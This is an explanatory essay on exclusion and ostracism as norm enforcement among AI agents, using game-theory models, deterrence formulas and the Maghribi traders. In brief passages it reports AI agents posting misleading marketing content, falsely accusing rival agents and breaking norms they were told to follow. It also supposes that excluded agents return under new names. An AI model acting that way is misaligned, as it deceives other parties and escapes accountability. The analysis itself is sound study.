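# Ostracism and exclusion as enforcement among many AI agents

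## What exclusion is and when it deters

Ostracism means shutting someone out of a group because the other members disapprove of what that person did. The word comes from the Greek for the potsherds on which citizens of ancient Athens voted to banish people they thought dangerous to the state. *Cooperation in a Repeated Prisoners’ Dilemma with Ostracism* (Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, 1989) gives later examples, including the disbarring of lawyers and the treatment of Captain Boycott, a land agent in nineteenth-century Ireland whose neighbours shunned him.

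An AI agent is a program that takes actions toward a goal without a person directing each step. People and companies now run agents that interact with one another, and some of what an agent does for its owner harms the others. For example, *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) describes marketing agents that compete for attention on social media and may post misleading content to get it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help us work out whether a community of agents could keep order by shutting out the ones that misbehave.

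### Norms, defectors and kinds of exclusion

Norms are a group's rules about what its members may, must and must not do (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *The Psychology of Normative Cognition*, 2020). They can be unwritten, and people enforce them with anything from a disapproving look to violence. A defector is a member that breaks a norm for its own gain, typically by taking the benefits of cooperation and giving too little back.

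Exclusion here means any refusal to deal with an agent because of what it did. When a group collectively decides to remove a member, that is expulsion. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026), for example, AI agents sharing a simulated fishery vote on rules, some of which deactivate a member.

Exclusion can also happen without any collective decision, when individuals each choose whom to deal with, which biologists call partner choice. Their standard example is the cleaner fish, which eats parasites off larger "client" fish and cheats by biting the client's tissue. A cheated client can swim away. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* describes laboratory experiments that used plastic plates of food as clients. Some plates moved away when the cleaner ate the food it liked best, and cleaners quickly learned to behave better with those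 plates than with plates that stayed in place.

A blocklist, a shared list of addresses or identities that its users refuse to deal with, falls somewhere between the two. *Overview of Best Email DNS-Based List (DNSBL) Operational Practices* (Lewis and Sergeant, 2012) describes the lists of internet addresses and domain names that mail operators use to filter spam. Someone else compiles the list, but each operator decides whether to use it.

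### The games

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest game in which a player gains by cheating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) illustrates it with a swap of caps. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must choose whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If both hand over their caps, each ends up with 3, and if both keep them, each has 1. But if Rose hands hers over and Bill keeps his, Bill has two caps worth 4 in total and Rose has nothing. Bill therefore does better by keeping his cap whatever Rose does. The same is true for Rose, so if both act sensibly, each ends up with 1 when they could have had 3.

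The public goods game extends the problem to a larger group. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) uses AI agents to repeat a laboratory version in which four players each receive 10 points and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund doubles and is split equally, so each point contributed gives the group two points but returns only half a point to the contributor. If everyone gives 10, everyone leaves with 20. If one player, a free rider, keeps its 10 while the others give theirs, it leaves with 25 (its own 10 plus a quarter of 60) and the others leave with 15 each. In one condition, the players could also vote against one another, and anyone who received two or more votes sat out the round and earned nothing.

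The same numbers show how exclusion differs from other punishments. Suppose the three contributors know who the free rider is and expect it to keep its points again.

| What the three contributors do | Free rider gets | Each contributor gets |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25 | 15 |
| Stop contributing too | 10 | 10 |
| Take a fine of 15 and share it out | 10 | 20 |
| Shut the free rider out | 0 | 20 |

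Defecting in retaliation works tolerably between two players, but in a group it also harms members who did nothing wrong. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, reject withdrawal as a general answer to free riding because the cooperators who withdraw also lose the benefits of cooperating. A fine harms only the offender and can leave the others richer. But a group can only fine a member whose property it can take, and Hirshleifer and Rasmusen observe that many groups lack this power and can only refuse to associate with the offender.

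Exclusion often hurts the remaining members more than the last row suggests. In this game, three players earn as much per head as four. When a group depends on its size, shutting out a member leaves the others worse off, so it is no longer obvious that they would carry out the threat.

Users of a common-pool resource, such as a pasture or a fishery, have an incentive to take too much, whereas players in a public goods game have an incentive to give too little. Suppose ten herdsmen share a pasture, and one more cow earns its owner 10 but does 20 worth of damage to the grass, so that each herdsman loses 2. The owner gains 8 overall, and the other nine lose 18 between them. Every herdsman has the same incentive to add cows, so the pasture is destroyed. Economists use the term "common-pool resource" only for resources that are hard to fence off, which makes it difficult for a group to protect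 one by exclusion.

In a repeated game, the same players meet again. If Bill and Rose swap caps every week, Bill may lose next week's swap if he keeps his cap this week. How much that matters to him depends on the discount factor, written δ, which is the weight a player gives to a payoff in the next round compared with the same payoff now. At δ = 0.9, 10 points next round count as 9 today, and 10 points in the round after that count as 8.1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the dilemma notes that δ can also stand for the probability that the game continues. So a δ of 0.9 also describes a perfectly patient player who thinks each round has a one-in-ten chance of being the last. An AI agent that its owner starts for one task and then deletes has a δ close to zero, at least if it counts only its own payoffs.

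Punishment also requires someone to carry it out. Suppose that one contributor in the four-player game can pester the free rider into giving its 10 points, but has to give up 1 point to do so. The larger fund brings each contributor another 5 points, so the one who did the pestering gains 4 and the other two gain 5. A member who cooperates but leaves punishment to others is a second-order free rider, and if every member does this, the original free rider goes unpunished. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) builds this problem into a game for AI agents. A punishment token takes 3 tokens from its target, but the punisher also loses by using it, so each agent has reason to hope that another will punish.

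### The deterrence condition

A member of the four-player group that defects once gets 25 by keeping its points, instead of the 20 it would get by contributing, so its one-time gain, g, is 5. If the others catch it, they exclude it permanently from the next round on. If it can then earn 12 a round, alone or in another group, instead of the 20 it would have earned inside, its outside option is 12 and its loss per round, d, is 8.

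With δ at 0.9, the loss in the next round counts as 7.2 today, the one after that as 6.48, and so on without end. The weights 0.9, 0.81, 0.729 and the rest add up to δ/(1 − δ), which is 9, so the whole loss comes to 72. The member may get away with it, though, so the loss has to be multiplied by p, the chance that the others identify the offender and exclude it. The threat deters when

p × d × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ g

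Here 72p must be at least 5, so p must be at least about 7%. With these numbers, a group can deter its members from defecting by catching and excluding one defector in fourteen. The same inequality applies to a member that plans to defect every round until someone catches it, because it faces the same choice each round.

The 7% threshold is very low because it assumes that exclusion lasts forever and that the member cares about the distant future. If δ falls to 0.5, the loss shrinks to 8, and p has to reach 62.5%. If δ stays at 0.9 but the group readmits the offender after one round, the loss is 7.2, and p has to be about 69%. One-round exclusion is enough in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model because defectors are always detected, provided that players are patient and a defector loses more from a round outside than it saves by shirking.

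The inequality also does not depend on whether the norm is worth having. In a two-round example from Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, six players would each earn 200 if they all ignored a bad custom. The threat of ostracism can make all six follow it in the first round, and each then earns 125. One of their illustrations is a group of traders who refuse to hire Black workers because they fear that the other traders will shun them.

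### What exclusion needs

The condition rests on four requirements. The first three are bundled together in p, and the fourth is d.

1. The group has to identify the offender. Sasaki and Uchida (2012), in *The evolution of cooperation by social exclusion*, whose model is favourable to exclusion, assume that spotting a defector costs little or nothing. They concede that if watching is expensive, members who don't bother to watch do better than those who do, and exclusion no longer holds full cooperation in place. Identification also has to be right. Agents in competition have a motive to accuse innocent rivals, as Ye and Steinhardt found with some of theirs.

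2. The others have to learn who it was. In the four-player game above, players changed partners after every round, so a free rider's next group had not seen what it did. Gossip carried the news. A blocklist does the same job among strangers, provided that the offender cannot simply return under a new name.

3. They have to be willing to act on it. Second-order free riding works against this, and so does any cost that the group bears by losing a member.

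4. The offender has to lose by it. The group must be able to withhold something, and the offender must be unable to get nearly as much elsewhere. If the member in the example could earn 19.5 outside instead of 12, the whole discounted loss would be 4.5, which is less than the gain of 5, and even certain exclusion would not deter it. Powerful members are hard to discipline partly for this reason.

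Because the first three multiply, moderate weakness in each produces serious weakness overall. A group that identifies 40% of defections, spreads news of 40% of those, and acts on 40% of what it hears has a p of 6.4%, just short of the 7% it needs.

If the group also mistakenly excludes 5% of its compliant members every round, the chance of excluding a defector has to rise from about 7% to about 15% to deter defection, with the other numbers unchanged. Complying then protects a member less, and deterrence depends on how much more likely a member is to be excluded if it defects than if it complies. Membership is also worth less, because nobody can expect to keep it for long.

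### Deterring an offender and containing one

Exclusion can protect a group in two ways. It can deter members from offending, because they do not want to be shut out, and it can contain a member that offends anyway, because once removed it can do no more harm there. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen cite an example of containment from nineteenth-century highland Albania, where clans had to avenge any wrong to a member and feuds were common. A clan would sometimes expel a man so reckless that he had become a liability, and by custom it did not answer for what he did afterwards.

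Containment does not require the offender to lose anything. It can work on a member that has an excellent outside option or ignores threats. The group loses whatever that member would have contributed had it behaved. Krasnow and colleagues make a related distinction for punishment in general, between merely lowering a free rider's payoff and turning the free rider into a contributor. They object that in many models free riders never change their behaviour, however often others punish them.

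If defections in an experiment fall once a group can expel members, members may have become more careful, or the group may only have lost its worst defectors. Evidence of deterrence has to come from the behaviour of members who are still in the group, preferably before anyone has been expelled.

### Two kinds of AI agent

Researchers have studied exclusion with two different kinds of program. One is the reinforcement-learning agent, which tries actions and receives numerical rewards. Training makes the actions that led to higher rewards more likely. The deterrence condition fits such an agent fairly naturally, but the agent can learn that defection leads to exclusion only by defecting, being excluded and receiving lower rewards, probably many times.

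A language-model agent is a large language model, like those behind chatbots, that acts through tools or messages. It may comply after reading in its instructions that the group removes offenders, even if it has never seen a removal. It may also disregard the threat, because it may not weigh gains against losses as the inequality assumes. Ye and Steinhardt tested some agents that had extra training on bad advice and insecure code, unrelated to the norms in question. These agents broke the norms far more often than the comparison group, although they were instructed to comply.

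In both kinds of study, the agent's loss is usually a number in a simulation. When a company runs an agent commercially, the company loses business if the agent is excluded, and it can respond by retraining the agent or sending it back under another name.

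## Theory: will the group carry out the threat?

A threat of exclusion does not deter an agent that expects the group to relent. Groups often have a reason to relent, because the harm is already done when they decide, and expelling the offender may only add to it. Game theorists call a threat credible if those who made it would want to carry it out when the time came.

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen open with a parable about whether a group will carry out its threat. The members of an imaginary tribe can fish alone or hunt together. The more of them hunt, the more meat there is per person, but custom obliges hunters to share with those who stayed at the lake, so nobody hunts. The elders then decree that the tribe will drive anyone who skips the hunt into the wilderness. The next day everyone turns up except a large man named Uurguu. He argues that he has as much reason as anyone to hunt tomorrow,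 and that each of them will have more meat if he does than if they drive him away. He says they should therefore overlook his absence, but the tribe expels him immediately.

Uurguu is right that expelling him would leave the hunters with less meat. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen set out to explain why self-interested hunters might expel him anyway, even without binding promises or a desire for revenge.

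### The game

Each round has two phases. In the ostracism phase, any member can expel any other with a single vote. In the dilemma phase, the remaining members each choose to cooperate or defect, and they share the output equally. A member who cooperates loses X. An outcast loses Y for the round and misses the next vote, and can then rejoin unless someone votes against it again.

Suppose the tribe has five members and hunting takes 10 in effort from each hunter. Five hunters bring home 100 in meat, and four bring home 64. Exile means a loss of 15 a round.

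| What happens in the round | Each of the other four gets | Uurguu gets |
|---|---|---|
| All five hunt | 10 | 10 |
| Four hunt and share with Uurguu | 2.8 | 12.8 |
| Four hunt after expelling Uurguu | 6 | −15 |
| Nobody hunts | 0 | 0 |

If Uurguu would have gone on shirking, the others gain by expelling him, since they get 6 instead of 2.8. They lose by it only if he would have kept his promise to hunt, and then each loses 4.

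The proof depends mainly on two assumptions. The first is that Y is larger than X, so a member loses more from a round in exile than they can gain by shirking. The second is that group size doesn't affect the payoff per member once everyone defects, so five people fishing alone do as well per head as four. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also assume that members lose nothing by voting and that everyone sees what everyone else does.

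Under the proposed strategy, called Banishment, a member hunts in every round except the last. It votes to expel anyone who has just shirked, voted to expel an innocent member, or failed to vote against an offender, and it votes against nobody else. A member that breaks the voting rules also shirks in the hunt that follows, because it expects to be an outcast in the next round.

### Working back from the last round

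When players know which round is the last, cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma normally breaks down. Nobody cooperates in the last round, because nobody can punish defection afterwards. Players therefore have nothing to lose by defecting in the round before it, and the same reasoning carries back to the first round. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also reason backwards from the last round, but they conclude that cooperation does not break down.

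1. In the last hunt, everyone shirks and gets 0.
2. In the vote just before it, members know that nobody is going to hunt. A smaller tribe will do no worse than a larger one, so expelling someone who shirked in the previous round costs them nothing.
3. In the last hunt but one, a shirker gains 2.8 and then gets −15 in the final round instead of 0. Every member therefore hunts, provided that δ is at least about 0.19.
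4. In the vote before that hunt, expelling an offender does have a price, because the tribe is about to hunt with one pair of hands fewer. But a member who withholds its vote saves nobody, since the others will vote anyway, and it becomes an outcast itself in the next round.
5. The same argument covers every earlier round. The threat is stronger there, because an outcast also misses a successful hunt and loses 25 instead of 15.

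The last round, which usually destroys cooperation, therefore makes the threat credible. Banishment also deals with second-order free riders by treating a failure to punish as an offence. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen argue that the whole group shares the benefit of sparing an offender, while the punishment for sparing him falls on individuals.

A simpler rule saves all the expulsions for the last round. This can also work, but only if a single round of exile outweighs everything a member gained by defecting in all the earlier rounds. If the game has no last round, a version of Banishment still supports cooperation among patient players. If exile is painful enough, it can even support cooperation among players too impatient to be deterred by retaliatory defection.

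### The final vote

The whole argument depends on the final vote, where members are equally willing to expel the offender or to let it stay. Game theorists call this a weak equilibrium. There is a second equilibrium, in which everyone always defects and nobody ever votes to expel.

Small changes can upset the final vote. If expelling someone has even a slight cost, such as a tax to pay for a prison, nobody votes to expel, shirkers in the round before go unpunished, and cooperation unravels as usual. A slight gain from expelling, such as a share of the outcast's property, is just as damaging, because members then expel one another however well they have behaved. The result also fails if members are better off in a larger group even when everyone in it defects.

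Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's remedy is "a little morality", a small satisfaction from voting against someone who deserves it. This breaks the tie in the final vote, and cooperation until the last round becomes the only equilibrium. It can also outweigh a small loss from expelling someone. Altruism, by contrast, would weaken the threat, because altruists would not want to hurt the offender. The morality can be weak because it only has to settle a vote about which members are otherwise indifferent, whereas a conscience that made people hunt without any threat would have to overcome the whole temptation to shirk.

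According to Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, the argument still holds if expulsion requires a majority vote, or the votes of everyone except the accused, and if expulsion is permanent. They do not apply it to companies that fix prices together. Such companies usually cannot expel a rival that undercuts them, and when they can, they would also gain by expelling one that had done nothing wrong. AI agents that compete for the same customers would have a similar motive.

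### If the whole group reconsiders

The 1989 proof shows that no single member gains by sparing Uurguu, but he was speaking to all four of the others. If they all agreed to spare him and not to punish one another for it, each would get 10 in the next hunt instead of 6. This is called renegotiation, and the proof does not rule it out.

Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, study renegotiation in a community whose members deal with one another in pairs. In their solution, a member that has cheated does penance by doing a favour for the next partner it meets and receiving nothing in return, while everyone else keeps cooperating. Afterwards, everyone returns to normal. Nobody wants to renegotiate, because the innocent partner gains from the punishment. When everyone can see every interaction, the community can cooperate as much as it could if renegotiation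 were impossible. When only the two partners see what happens between them, the possibility of renegotiation reduces the benefits of cooperation, but the fraction lost shrinks towards zero as the community grows.

In the tribe, penance might mean that Uurguu hunts the next day and eats none of the meat. Each of the others would get 15, which is better than letting him off (10) or expelling him (6). Uurguu would get −10, which is bad enough to deter him but better than exile. Expulsion wastes what the offender could have produced, so a group that can demand penance has little reason to expel anyone who will perform it.

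A smaller faction could also abandon the punishment. *Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026) illustrates this with three women choosing room-mates every month, when only two can share a room. Ann would most like to live with Bella, Bella with Carol, and Carol with Ann. Each values her favourite at 3, the other woman at 2 and being left out at 1. Suppose Ann and Bella share. Bella and Carol would both gain by moving in together, but if they do, Ann and Carol will pair up from the following month and leave Bella out. Ann will then be tempted to take Bella back, since she prefers her to Carol. If Ann gives in, Bella and Carol will pair up and leave her out. When the discount factor δ is at least 1/2, nobody gives in.

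The scheme works because it treats the members of a faction differently. Carol helps to shut Bella out because she gets the room-mate she likes best. Ali and Liu find that punishments in which everyone acts alike, such as all defecting after one defection, typically fail against factions, because all the players want to call them off. They also find that secret payments undermine schemes that treat members differently, because a faction whose members can secretly compensate one another can act as a single player, which is hard for the rest of the group to punish. An offender who could bribe voters in secret would have to buy every vote under Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's rule, but only about half of them under majority rule.

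### Enforcing a bad custom

The same reasoning explains how the threat sustains a bad custom in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's example, which has six players, two rounds and no discounting. In each round, every player gets 100 if all six ignore the custom and 25 if all six follow it. If they split, those who ignore it get 40 and those who follow it get nothing. A player does better by ignoring the custom whatever the others do, so without exclusion all six ignore it and each earns 200 over the two rounds.

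Suppose that the players expel anyone who ignores the custom in the first round, and that an outcast gets −150 in the second. A player who is the only one to ignore it gets 40 and then −150, a total of −110. A player who conforms gets 25 and then 100, because everyone drops the custom in the second round, when no vote remains. All six therefore conform and earn 125 each. As before, they are willing to carry out the threat because the 100 that each expects in the second round does not depend on how many players are left.

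The efficient outcome, in which everyone ignores the custom and nobody votes, is also an equilibrium. Many theorists would expect players who can communicate to settle on it, but Hirshleifer and Rasmusen think history can leave a society stuck in the worse equilibrium. One of their examples is duelling, in which men accepted challenges because they feared public contempt.

### When excluding a free rider pays

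Sasaki and Uchida replace calculating players with players who copy whoever is doing well. In their main example, players meet in random groups of five and play a single public goods game. Each can put 1 into a pot, which is tripled and shared equally. Strategies that earn more spread through the population, and occasionally a player switches strategy at random.

In the first model, cooperators pay to fine free riders. A lone punisher in a population of free riders gets back 0.6 of the 1 it contributes and also pays for four fines. Almost all the free riders never meet it and earn 0. The punisher does worse than they do however large the fine is, so its strategy does not spread. Even where punishers are common, cooperators who leave the fining to others save money every time a free rider appears, so the punishers slowly dwindle and free riders eventually take over.

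Exclusion changes the result because excluded free riders get no share of the pot. A lone excluder that shuts out four free riders keeps all 3 points from its own contribution, for a profit of 2 before the cost of excluding. If that cost is below 0.5 per free rider, the excluder earns more than the free riders do and its strategy spreads. Unlike Uurguu, these free riders never reform, so shutting them out loses no future contributions.

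Second-order free riders remain a temptation. Within any one group, a cooperator that excludes nobody earns more than an excluder, because it saves the cost. But an excluder, if its exclusions always succeed, never has to share with a free rider, while other cooperators sometimes land in a group that contains no excluder. Averaged over all groups, excluders can therefore come out ahead. With n players in a group, a contribution c, a multiplier r and a cost γ per exclusion, the two strategies earn the same when the proportion of excluders is

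1 − (γn/rc)^(1/(n − 2))

At a cost of 0.03, the share of excluders settles at about 63%, because they become more common below that level and less common above it. This is well inside the safe range, since about 4.5% are enough to stop free riders from spreading. The balance depends on a few free riders continuing to appear. Without them, excluders and other cooperators earn the same, so the share of excluders can drift.

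Sasaki and Uchida also model exclusion that fails half the time. At a cost of 0.03 per free rider, excluders take over the population from any starting point. They do better than with perfect exclusion because each extra excluder makes a free rider less likely to escape. A lone free rider escapes three excluders one time in eight, and a fourth excluder halves that chance. At costs of 0.13 and 0.18, excluders cannot spread from very small numbers, but once common they persist alongside other cooperators. At 0.28, second-order free riding reduces their numbers until free riders take over. If each attempt succeeds less than about 4.5% of the time, the strategy fails however low the cost.

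The advantage also depends on excluding several free riders at once. A lone excluder that can remove only one of four free riders still shares its pot with the other three and makes a loss. With a cost of 0.03, it has to remove at least three to profit.

In the published version of their paper, Sasaki and Uchida acknowledge that they model only exclusion that benefits the excluder, although they cite an experiment in which exclusion worked even when it cost the excluders money in the short run. They therefore explain why people would shut out someone who only takes, while Hirshleifer and Rasmusen explain why people might shut out someone they would rather keep.

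### Later models

When exclusion and fines compete directly, exclusion does better. *Competitions between prosocial exclusions and punishments in finite populations* (Liu, Chen and Szolnoki, 2017) compares individuals who pay for each free rider they fine or exclude with members of a "pool", who pay a fixed fee in advance for an institution that does this for them. If only free riders are sanctioned, individual excluders are the most common type. If cooperators who do not pay for exclusion are also excluded, pool excluders take over the population. Sasaki and Uchida's preliminary simulations had suggested that excluding such cooperators was unnecessary, but their excluders paid no fee in advance.

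A fixed fee brings back the problem that Sasaki and Uchida conceded for costly monitoring, because excluders pay it even when everyone cooperates. *Evolutionary dynamics in the public goods games* (2018) proves that in a population of pool excluders and cooperators who don't exclude, the non-excluders always increase their share, because excluders earn less by exactly the amount of the fee, however small it is.

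*Early exclusion leads to cyclical cooperation in repeated group interactions* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) models games that last ten rounds on average, in which excluders give up some of their payoff to monitor the group. Cooperators who do not monitor displace the excluders, free riders exploit and displace the cooperators, and excluders then displace the free riders, which restarts the cycle. Cooperators are the most common type on average, but periods of low cooperation keep recurring. With the values used in the main example, excluders have to act by about the eighth round, because free riders who stay longer have already taken too much.

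Groups can reduce the burden of exclusion by taking turns. In *Benefits of asynchronous exclusion for the evolution of cooperation* (Quan, Zheng and colleagues, 2019), excluders act one after another and stop as soon as one succeeds. If there are five excluders and exclusion never fails, only one has to act, so the average burden falls to a fifth of what it would be if all five acted. At a success rate of 50%, it falls to about 39%. When exclusion rarely succeeds, taking turns helps little because most of the excluders still have to try.

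A group can also refuse to admit a bad candidate. In the simulations in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nakamaru and Yokoyama, 2014), cooperation collapsed when anyone could join a group, but lasted when every existing member had to approve a newcomer based on its reputation.

### What AI agents may lack

In Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's model, members are identical and see every action and every vote. Real agents may depend heavily on one particular member, and they may receive false reports or none. Banishment also requires members to notice who failed to punish. This is easy in an open vote but much harder when each agent decides separately whom to deal with, because an agent that keeps trading with an outcast may leave no public record.

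An AI agent that monitors others uses computation or pays fees whether or not it finds an offender. Ongoing burdens of this kind allow second-order free riders to return. *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance* (2026) notes that rigid exclusion can also provoke retaliation from those excluded, a risk that neither of the main models includes.

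If several agents run on copies of the same language model, they may all respond to a plea like Uurguu's in the same way, without negotiating. The 1989 proof shows that the threat can withstand one lenient member at a time, but it doesn't cover many members becoming lenient together.

But software may make some threats easier to carry out. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen deliberately rule out commitment, so the group members in their model expel an offender only if they are willing to when the time comes. An operator can instead write a program that refuses to deal with any agent on a list, whatever that agent offers. If other agents can inspect the program, they can see the threat before they decide how to behave. *Safe Pareto Improvements* (2024) studies games in which players submit programs that can read one another's code. These programs can also renegotiate, so an agent that can read code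 might look for one that will make an exception.

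## Theory: reporting defectors and recognising them when they return

Everyone in Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe could see that Uurguu had skipped the hunt. But when two agents deal in private, nobody else knows whether one of them cheated. A community can then exclude the cheater only if the victim reports it, and the exclusion lasts only if members recognise the cheater when it comes back.

### Why a victim may keep quiet

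*Ostracism and Forgiveness* (Ali and Miller, 2016) shows that a victim may do better by hiding the defection and cheating someone else than by reporting it.

Their simplest example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third person sees neither the meeting nor what happens there. At each meeting, both partners choose how much effort to make. An effort of e lowers the payoff of the person who makes it by e² and raises the partner's by e + e². If both make the same effort, each ends up with e. If only one makes an effort, the other gets e + e² without making any. Cheating therefore gains e², so the temptation to cheat grows faster with effort than the benefit of cooperating.

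Suppose each pair meets once a month on average and future payoffs lose value at a rate of 10% a month. The future of a partnership is then worth ten times the payoff from one meeting. If Ann cheats Bob at effort e and loses only him as a partner, she gains e² and loses 10e, so she cooperates at any effort up to 10. If she would lose Carol as well, she loses 20e and cooperates at any effort up to 20. In general, the two limits are λ/r and 2λ/r, where λ is the rate of meetings and r is the discount rate.

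The limit of 20 assumes that Carol finds out immediately. If she has to hear it from Bob, Ann may meet her first and cheat her too. This lowers the limit to about 13.2, assuming that Bob always tells the truth. But Bob has a choice:

1. Ann has cheated him. If exclusion is permanent, his partnership with her is over whatever he does next.
2. He meets Carol, who has heard nothing and expects the usual effort of 13.2.
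3. If he tells her, they both know that he has only one partnership left to lose, so she can trust him only up to an effort of 10. He gets 10 now and a future worth 100, a total of 110.
4. If he says nothing, she makes an effort of 13.2. He makes none, gets 13.2 + 13.2², or about 188, and loses her as a partner.

Bob does better by keeping quiet about Ann and cheating Carol, as he would at any usual effort above 10. Carol could trust him with more than 10 only because he also stood to lose Ann's cooperation. Permanently excluding Ann removes that reason for trust, and Carol would learn this if Bob reported Ann.

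The community can therefore rely on Bob's report only if the usual effort is 10 or less, which each pair could sustain without a third person's help. Ali and Miller prove that this holds for any number of players. Their proof considers a player whom everyone except one partner has recently cheated, when that partner doesn't know about it. They assume that players can hide past dealings but cannot invent them, which would give players even more ways to deceive one another. Rewards for whistle-blowers can raise the limit, but a similar argument shows that a limit remains.

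### Letting offenders back in

If the community will eventually readmit Ann, Bob again has something to lose. If he reports her and cooperates with Carol, he stays in the community and can work with Ann when she returns. If he cheats Carol instead, he may still be excluded when Ann returns.

In Ali and Miller's scheme, a separate public random signal ends each offender's exclusion. They prove that this supports more cooperation than permanent exclusion if r < 2λ(n − 3), where n is the number of players, a condition that requires at least four players. They show in an appendix that the gain disappears if the community readmits all offenders at the same moment, because Bob's exclusion would then end when Ann's did.

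The improvement can be small. With four players and the numbers above, their formulas give a limit of about 10.6, and the best policy keeps an offender out for about five and a half years on average. Penance like that in Ali, Miller and Yang's model works better, at least among three players, where it supports an effort of 13.2, as much as if victims always told the truth. Ali and Miller say the scheme is hard to extend to four or more players, who cannot be sure what the others know about who is guilty.

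| Arrangement among three players | Highest effort |
|---|---|
| Each pair enforces its own dealings | 10 |
| Permanent exclusion, and everyone learns of cheating immediately | 20 |
| Permanent exclusion, and victims always report | 13.2 |
| Permanent exclusion, and victims report only if it pays them | 10 |
| Exclusion until the offender has done penance | 13.2 |

Another remedy is to make silence about a meeting suspicious. Suppose Carol knows that Bob met Ann last week and that, if the meeting went well, he could prove that it did. If he shows her no proof, she can infer that something went wrong, and permanent exclusion works again. Partners could make their meetings known by signing a time-stamped notice before each one and sending it to a public register. Proof that a meeting took place is not enough on its own, because both partners would then prefer to say that it went well. AI agents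 that deal with one another through a platform may leave fuller records, so the community might not need the victim's report.

### Markets where only one side can cheat

Victims who cannot profit by cheating have no reason to hide the truth. Ali and Miller (2022), in *Communication and Cooperation in Markets*, study buyers who choose how much to pay and sellers who choose what quality to deliver. If both choose at the same time, both can cheat, and permanent exclusion again does no better than leaving each pair to enforce cooperation on its own.

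If the buyer pays first, only the seller can profit by cheating, because the seller can withhold the goods from a buyer who underpays. Sellers therefore don't need to consider what else a buyer has to lose, so a buyer can safely reveal that another seller cheated. Even when traders cannot prove what they say, permanent exclusion then supports as much trade as it would if they had to tell the truth.

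Ali and Miller give eBay as an example. At first, buyers and sellers could both cheat, and having them rate each other failed to produce reliable reviews. Once buyers paid through PayPal, the site no longer needed ratings of buyers, and sellers' ratings affected how much they earned.

The result fails if the same traders sometimes buy and sometimes sell, as many AI agents might. A buyer who knows about a cheat could then keep quiet in order to cheat someone when it next sells. The model's buyers neither gain nor lose by reporting, so a small burden or a fear of retaliation could silence them. A buyer whose report can ruin a seller might also use that power for extortion. Reports from rival sellers are even less reliable.

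### The Maghribi traders

The standard historical example of exclusion through gossip is a group of Jewish merchants from the Muslim lands west of Egypt, who traded across the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. Historians know about them mainly from the Cairo Geniza, a synagogue storeroom for discarded papers. A merchant in Old Cairo might send goods to a colleague in Palermo to sell for him. The colleague could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference.

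Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, restates his long-held view that these traders stayed honest mainly because a cheat would lose the business of the whole group. Edwards and Ogilvie (2008), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions and Social Capital*, quote the rules as he first described them in 1989. Members employed only other members and agreed never to employ anyone who had cheated a member. They did not hold it against someone if he cheated a known cheat.

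Greif also explains why merchants would respect the exclusion even if nobody punished them for ignoring it. A man whom nobody else will employ has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant is better off hiring someone with a clean record. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen's tribe had to punish members who failed to punish, whereas these merchants avoided outcasts out of self-interest, provided each expected the others to do the same.

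One of Greif's cases is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling another trader's money. Abūn complained that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody would go into business with him. The historian Jessica Goldberg, whom Greif quotes, found that he cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network. In another case, a Tunisian trader wrote that people who owed him money had conspired to withhold it after hearing accusations against him. The leader of the region's Jewish community reassured him that his accuser had behaved this way before and that people remembered it. The risk to an accuser's own reputation may have discouraged false reports.

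Edwards and Ogilvie reject the whole account. They argue that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders did business with outsiders. They also point to evidence of legal enforcement. Maghribi traders took disputes to Jewish and Muslim courts and often used formal partnerships alongside informal cooperation, and the authorities sometimes sent soldiers to make a debtor pay. In the published version of their article, Edwards and Ogilvie accept that some of the traders formed a web of trusted associates that helped to enforce contracts.

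Greif replies that he never denied that the traders used courts. His question is whether courts could keep a distant colleague honest. He says the works that Edwards and Ogilvie cite mention only four disputes of this kind in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones. He also thinks that courts supported the reputation system by making misconduct public, and that they probably reduced the need for costly collective punishment by settling some disputes.

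The letters in these cases suggest that accusations spread and that traders who had lost nothing acted on them. They are weaker evidence that exclusion alone could have kept order, because the traders always had courts as well.

Ali and Miller apply their 2022 result to Greif's merchants. A merchant first decides whether to entrust his goods to someone, and only the person who receives them can cheat, so the merchant has no reason to lie afterwards about whether he was cheated. This is less certain if the same men took both roles, as Greif's rule about cheating a known cheat implies they sometimes did.

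### The cost of cheap names

Maghribi traders could not easily change their identities. Abūn signed a letter with the name of his birthplace to stress that he belonged to the group. On the internet, changing identity may take a few keystrokes. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who invented an eating disorder to gain sympathy in an online support group. When the group found out and drove her away, she joined one for survivors of sexual abuse. That group banished her too, and she moved on to another.

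In their model, members of a large community meet at random each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can look up the record attached to any name, but members can take a new name for free. Some members leave after each round, and the same number of genuine newcomers replace them.

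If names were permanent, members could sustain full cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who had just defected. When members can change names freely, a defector can return and pass for a newcomer. The community therefore has to treat newcomers badly enough that nobody wants to start again under a new name. Friedman and Resnick call this "paying your dues", where a newcomer cooperates with an established member who sometimes defects against them.

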